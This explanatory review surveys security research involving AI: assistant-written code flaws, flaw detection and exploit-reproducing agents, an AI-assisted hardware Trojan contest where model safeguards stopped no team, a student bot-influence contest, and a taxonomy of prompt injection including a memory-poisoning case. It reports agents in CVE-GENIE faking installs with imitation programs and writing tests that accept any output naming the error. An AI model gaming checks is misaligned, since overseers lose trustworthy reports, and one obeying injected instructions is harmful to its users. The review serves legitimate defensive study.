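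So the test gives fairly good evidence that the assistant did not raise the rate of severe flaws per line by more than 10%, but it does not show that the assistant had no effect. Readers have misunderstood the margin. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, treats the 10% as an increase the experiment measured.

The result also depends on whether flaws are counted per line or per function. The assisted students had 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, against 2.09 for the others. They wrote more code overall, and longer functions would lower the rate per line without making any function safer. Either way, the difference was small. The group also had Codex write the whole program by itself and checked five of its attempts, which had 2.02 severe flaws per function, about the same as the students' code.

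The researchers then traced where the flaws in the assisted group's code came from. The students had written 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws, so lines from the model were about as risky as their own. But the students and the model could also repeat each other's mistakes. In one common mistake, a program saved the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, and would fail if something else freed that memory. Twenty-four assisted students ended up with this flaw. In 17 cases it had first appeared in a suggestion, and when a student made the mistake first, the model often repeated it. One student saw it in 69 suggestions, accepted five of them and had four instances in the finished program.

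Sandoval and colleagues concluded that assistants "do not introduce new security risks". Their study used only one assignment in one programming language, which is too little evidence for such a general claim, though they did call for larger studies with more varied users.

### A less favourable result from Stanford

Three months later, a group at Stanford University reported nearly the opposite. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks in which security mattered. On four of the five tasks analysed, people with an assistant wrote less secure code. They were also more confident that their code was secure.

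| | Sandoval and colleagues | Perry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People with and without an assistant | 29 and 29 | 33 and 14 |
| Task | One program of 11 functions | Five short, separate tasks |
| Languages | C | Python, JavaScript and C |
| Time allowed | Two weeks | Two hours |
| Measure | Flaws per line and per function | Grade for each answer |

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. The shopping list mainly required care with memory, which the students had met in their courses. Several of the Stanford tasks required specialist knowledge, and code written without that knowledge could still work perfectly. When asked to encrypt and decrypt a message, 7 of the 33 people with an assistant gave a fully secure answer, compared with 6 of the 14 without. One person received code that used a good cipher but left out the tag that reveals whether someone has tampered with the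 message. The person assumed the tag was unnecessary because the assistant hadn't returned it.

On a database task, 12 of the 33 people with an assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 1 of the 14 without. Everyone could search the internet, but Perry and colleagues suggest people with an assistant may have done so less. On another task, some people learned the safe method from a web search.

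The one task in C gave mixed results, with no large difference in security, so the two groups' findings roughly agree for C, the language both tested. However, this was only a single task, and the assistant kept producing JavaScript instead of C.

The Stanford evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The pattern across four tasks is still some evidence of a difference, and *Lost at C* cannot rule it out because its students did no comparable tasks.

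### What happened to the 40%

GitHub kept updating Copilot, so the original measurement soon went out of date. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of the study with a newer version and found that the share of vulnerable programs had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. The original paper's figure for Python was 38.35%, not 36.54%. The discrepancy seems to come from a single copying error, which turned 11 vulnerable programs out of 21 into 1 out of 22.

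The improvement was uneven. In one SQL injection scenario, vulnerable suggestions fell from 8 of 12 to none of 16, and passwords written directly into the code disappeared. But in a scenario that loaded data from an untrusted source, vulnerable suggestions rose from 5 of 19 to 17 of 22. The new study also used a later version of CodeQL and removed duplicates more strictly, so some of the change may not be due to Copilot.

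*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined Copilot code that developers had put into real projects, which was closer to ordinary use than repeating the same scenarios. According to Majdinasab and colleagues, more than 35% of those snippets contained flaws, of 42 different types. A later review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), gives 24.5% for the JavaScript snippets. The complaint about artificial scenarios does not apply to these figures, but they still lack a human baseline.

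All of these measurements of newly written code were made on assistants from the early 2020s, so they are very weak evidence about the models that programmers use in 2026. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) still cites the original figure of 40% as the share of Copilot's recommendations that contained vulnerabilities, without mentioning that Pearce's group had picked the scenarios because they were risky.

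## Sydney since 2023: vulnerabilities, contests and misinformation

UNSW's *CSE welcomes Dr Aditya Joshi and Dr Hammond Pearce* announced in July 2023 that Pearce had joined the School of Computer Science and Engineering from NYU. It dates his distinguished paper award from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy to 2022, a year before the symposium published the repair study, so the award was probably for the Copilot study. Pearce was a lecturer when he appeared on the UNSW podcast episode *Engineering the Future of Cybersecurity*. He has since become a senior lecturer and has kept his visiting post at NYU.

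At UNSW he teaches a project course in which large groups of students design for FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can change after manufacture. He also builds cheap circuit boards that his security students can attack and then learn to defend. His research funders include the Australian Research Council, the science agency CSIRO and Intel. UNSW Sydney lists *CGP-Tuning*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Yulei Sui and others on adapting language models to detect flaws in code.

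### Recognising a flaw and reproducing one

The New York experiments had tested whether models wrote flawed code and whether they could repair it. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested whether eight models could recognise it. Saad Ullah is a researcher at Boston University, and Pearce was a co-author. The team built a test called SecLLMHolmes from 228 pieces of code:

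- 48 were short programs that the team wrote in C and Python. For each of eight CWE types there were three flawed programs and three corrected ones.
- 30 came from real projects, including Linux. They were the flawed and corrected versions of code for 15 flaws that became public in 2023, after the models' training data ended.
- 150 were altered programs, with changes that should not mislead a human expert, such as extra spaces or new variable names.

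The team asked each model whether a short program contained a particular type of flaw, and why. Half of the 48 programs were safe, so guessing would get about 24 right. GPT-4, the best of the eight models, got 27 right with a plain question and 43 with the best prompts, which gave it worked examples or told it to reason in steps. The team chose the best of 17 prompts using the same 48 programs, so 43 is probably a little high.

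One program replaced certain characters in a text with longer codes. It reserved four spaces for each character, but the code for "&" takes five, so a text full of ampersands would overflow the reserved memory. The team asked GPT-4 a plain question about the program ten times, and every answer was wrong. A Google model was right nine times out of ten, but at least one of those answers attributed the flaw to a missing length check that was in fact present.

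Small changes to the code also affected the answers, and GPT-4 was wrong in 17% of these tests. Naming an unsafe function "non_vulnerable" made models more likely to accept it, which suggests that they relied partly on names rather than on what the code did.

The models did worst on the real projects. They missed flaws and often reported flaws in code that the developers had already fixed. These false alarms would waste programmers' time, and the team concluded that the models were not ready for this work.

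Two years later, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, gave newer models a different task, starting from entries in the CVE catalogue. Each entry has its own identifier and may include a description, the affected versions, the CWE type, and links to advice and a patch. Entries are mainly meant to tell administrators what to update, so they often lack what a researcher needs to reproduce the flaw. Reproducing it requires a working copy of the old software and an exploit (a program or input that triggers the flaw). Experts in an earlier project spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws by hand, nearly ten hours for each.

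The team's system, CVE-GENIE, divides the work among several agents with access to a command line:

1. It downloads the vulnerable version of the software and summarises what the CVE entry, patch and advisory reveal.
2. It installs the software and checks that it works.
3. It writes an exploit and runs it.
4. It writes a separate test to confirm that the exploit triggered the right flaw.

Other agents, called critics, review the last three steps. They were needed partly because an agent that could not install a program sometimes built a simple imitation and used that instead. In one case, an agent's test accepted any output that contained the name of the expected error, which an exploit could just print. After a critic objected, the agent rewrote the test to check that the error came from the vulnerable software.

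CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, or 51%, in up to three runs each, with limits of $5 and 45 minutes. The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, the cost per success was about $5.44. The system reproduced 73% of the flaws in software libraries but only 18% of those in desktop applications.

The division of labour seems to have mattered. On 15 flaws that the full system could reproduce consistently, a version without feedback between agents succeeded only five times, and a single agent using OpenAI's o3 model failed every time. This comparison favours the full system, though, because the team chose flaws that system had already reproduced.

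| | SecLLMHolmes (2023) | CVE-GENIE (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Say whether code contains a type of flaw | Trigger a flaw already known to exist |
| Information | The code, sometimes with examples or a definition | The CVE entry and source code, often with a patch or advisory |
| Models | Eight, including GPT-4 | Mainly OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| Tools | None | Command line and files |
| Result | At best 43 of 48 short programs; poor on real projects | 428 of 841 real flaws |
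| Cost | Not given | $2.77 per CVE on average |

The two success rates measure different abilities. CVE-GENIE was told that every program had a flaw, and it could run an exploit, check the result and try again. It never had to recognise safe programs, a task that was one of the 2023 models' main weaknesses.

Together, the studies show that by 2025 agents could do long, practical security tasks on real software for a few dollars. They don't show that models had become better at finding unknown flaws, or how much of the progress came from better models rather than from tools and repeated attempts. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

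CVE-GENIE could also help attackers, since many people are slow to install patches. The team included only flaws that already had a public patch, and published the system because they judged that defenders would benefit more.

### A contest in sabotaging chips

In New York, Pearce had asked GPT-4 to put a backdoor into his own processor, and it did. A student contest, the AI Hardware Attack Challenge, then gave other people a similar task. *Lowering the Bar* (2025), by Blocklove, Pearce and Karri, describes the contest, and NYU Tandon's profile page *Hammond Pearce* summarises the paper. For two years, entrants used generative AI to add hardware Trojans, or hidden malicious changes, to open-source chip designs, and then had to demonstrate a working attack. Some Trojans gave access to protected memory, some leaked encryption keys and others crashed the system.

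Two undergraduate teams who knew little about chip design or security produced flaws that a standard scoring system rated as medium to high severity. The most effective entries came from teams that had built automated tools, which found a suitable place in a design and inserted the Trojan with little human help. The models' safeguards did not stop any of these teams.

The novices' success shows that a lack of expertise is no longer a sure barrier. The contest can't be used to estimate how often a novice would succeed, because entrants to a hacking contest are unusually motivated and those who fail may never submit anything. It had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't measure how much the models helped. The entrants started with an open design that they were free to change, whereas a real attacker would also have to get the change into a company's design and past its engineers.

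If someone did manage that, the damage could be hard to undo, because nobody can patch a flaw in a finished chip as they would in software. On the podcast, Pearce told UNSW that the contest had shown AI makes such attacks easier, but that AI can also help defenders by searching large amounts of data for unusual behaviour. He added that defenders have to get everything right, because attackers need to find only one mistake.

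### Capture the Narrative

Pearce told UNSW that it was "pretty obvious" people would use conversational AI to make spam bots, because it was so good at writing short texts. In 2024 he began a side project on the problem, which became a contest called Capture the Narrative. Vassar, Masood and Pearce (2026), in *On Capturing the Narrative*, describe its first run, in which student teams spent four weeks trying to sway a presidential election in a fictional country called Kingston. The main rules were:

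- The organisers assigned teams alternately to the two candidates.
- Each team could run up to 40 bots, plus one account operated by a person, on a social network built for the contest.
- The voters were 4,000 AI characters. Each had a profile of 40 characteristics, such as age, job and political opinions, and could change its mind after reading posts or news.
- A team gained points when a voter who had read its posts changed an opinion, and more points if the change came close to election day.
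- It also gained points for likes and reposts, and when an AI journalist quoted one of its posts.

The contest drew 108 teams from 18 Australian universities. Their bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the network and roughly 65,000 per team. Points for likes and reposts encouraged this volume. Students later described their methods, and in seven of the 44 descriptions they said their team had given up on subtle persuasion and turned to spam.

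The contest was meant to teach students to recognise manipulation. The organisers drew on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weak form of manipulation helps people resist it later. They surveyed 256 students beforehand and 83 afterwards, and found no significant change in students' confidence that they could spot bots.

Vassar and colleagues did find an unwanted change in how students felt about spreading misinformation. Before the contest, students tended to agree that they would feel guilt, regret or anxiety about doing so. Afterwards, they were typically neutral or mildly disagreed, although their stated ethical views stayed much the same. Vassar and colleagues suggest that a competitive game with no real victims may reduce people's discomfort. Students may also have answered with the game in mind rather than real life. The survey cannot separate these explanations, because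 there was no comparison group and about two thirds of the original respondents did not return.

The paper also reports that 59% of students could not tell rival teams' bots from the organisers' AI characters, but this figure combines the 27% who said they found this difficult with the 32% who gave a neutral answer. The survey asked students for their opinion and did not test their ability, and both kinds of account were automated, so the figure is weak evidence of how well students can distinguish bots from people. Pearce's comment to UNSW that students "weren't that good at spotting" fake content therefore goes further than these results support.

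In the same interview, published in February 2026, he said that students with laptops and about $3 could build influence campaigns "every bit as powerful as what governments would have done 10 years ago". The contest supports part of this claim, since small teams produced a very large number of posts. Half of the students surveyed said building a bot was easy, though those who had never used Python found it harder.

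The contest doesn't show that the posts would persuade real voters. Every voter was a language model following rules that the organisers had written. When a voter's opinion changed, every team whose posts it had recently read got credit, so the scores can't be used to identify which posts caused the change. There was also no election without bots for comparison. The organisers plan to reward lasting changes of opinion more than the volume of posts, and to add a defensive stage in which students try to find and stop their rivals' bots.

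### Reading circuit boards

A few months after the UNSW interview, Pearce helped write a benchmark that partly tests his view that hardware is harder than software for AI because examples are scarce and feedback is slow. *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan and Turnbull, 2026), which Tan also co-wrote, examined whether language models could understand the design of a printed circuit board, which connects the components of an electronic device.

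The team wrote 480 yes-or-no questions about eight open-source projects, from a fan controller with 25 components to a farming robot with 262. A third were about connections, such as whether a certain chip was connected to ground. Another third required a component's datasheet, and the rest were about voltages and currents in a simulation.

They gave the models the designs in different forms, including the files that the design software normally exports and a simplified text version. The text version left out details such as where symbols appear on the page, but added simulation results that the team had already calculated.

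| Model | Exported files | Simplified text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 86% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 55% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 84% |

The team acknowledged that the correct answers were not evenly split between "yes" and "no". The published scores imply that a little under two thirds were "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would have beaten the two weaker models on the exported files. All four models scored well above that level with the simplified text. The team also tested GPT-5.4 Nano on a quarter of the questions using PDF drawings, a format engineers often use to exchange designs, and it got only 43% right.

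These results point to a cause that Pearce did not mention in the interview, which is that hardware designs often come in forms that are hard for models to process. The same model could do far better on the same board when the team presented the information differently. The simplified version also included simulation results, so feedback may matter too. The team's smaller tests don't settle which change mattered more. On a quarter of the questions, Gemini scored 83% with the exported files, with or without the simulation results. It scored 70% with only the simplified list of connections and 92% with both the list and the simulation results.

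The benchmark can't confirm his main claim, because it has no matching software test. It also measures reading, which is easier than design. A model that can determine whether a chip is connected to ground may be unable to choose the right chip or lay out a board that works.

### Prompt injection

Agents such as those in CVE-GENIE read text from many sources, and an attacker may have written some of it. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in a document, email or web page in the hope that an agent will follow them. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers wrongly treat prompt injection as a single kind of attack. Jiamin Chang, of UNSW, did the work during an internship at Microsoft, and Pearce is a co-author.

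They begin with the problem that the same sentence can be harmless or an attack. Suppose a document says to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user has asked the agent to follow the document's instructions, the agent should send it. If the user has asked only for a summary, it should not. A filter that sees only the sentence cannot know which is right, so the team classifies each attack together with the user's request and the system that the agent runs on. They ask nine questions:

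- Does the system trust the source of the instruction?
- Is the attack in one piece, or spread over several?
- Can the user see it?
- Could a person understand it without decoding or translating it?
- Does it take effect only under some condition?
- Does it try to change the agent's memory or settings?
- Is it related to the user's task?
- Does it change which actions the agent takes, or only their content?
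- Does it let the agent finish the original task?

The answers affect which defences can work. If an invoice contains an instruction to make a payment when the user wanted only a summary, a defence that limits the agent to the planned actions can block it. If the instruction is to report a total of $50 instead of $500, the agent still only writes a summary, so the same defence does not block it. Attacks on memory cause a different problem. In a real case involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant, an instruction in an ordinary-looking document was saved to the assistant's memory and affected later conversations, so removing the document would not have removed the instruction.

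Chang and colleagues then used the questions to examine nine benchmarks for testing defences. Most concentrated on visible, readable attacks that came in one piece and took effect immediately. One benchmark had 208,095 different attacks but only four scenarios, and 13% of the possible pairs of characteristics appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. The team also altered 40 cases from one benchmark to fill some of the gaps, and some of the altered versions succeeded where the originals had failed.

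A company that tests its agent on one of these benchmarks could therefore get a good score and still be open to attacks the benchmark leaves out. The 13% figure probably understates the gap, because it counts only pairs of characteristics. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, and a set of tests can include every pair of answers while missing most of the full combinations.
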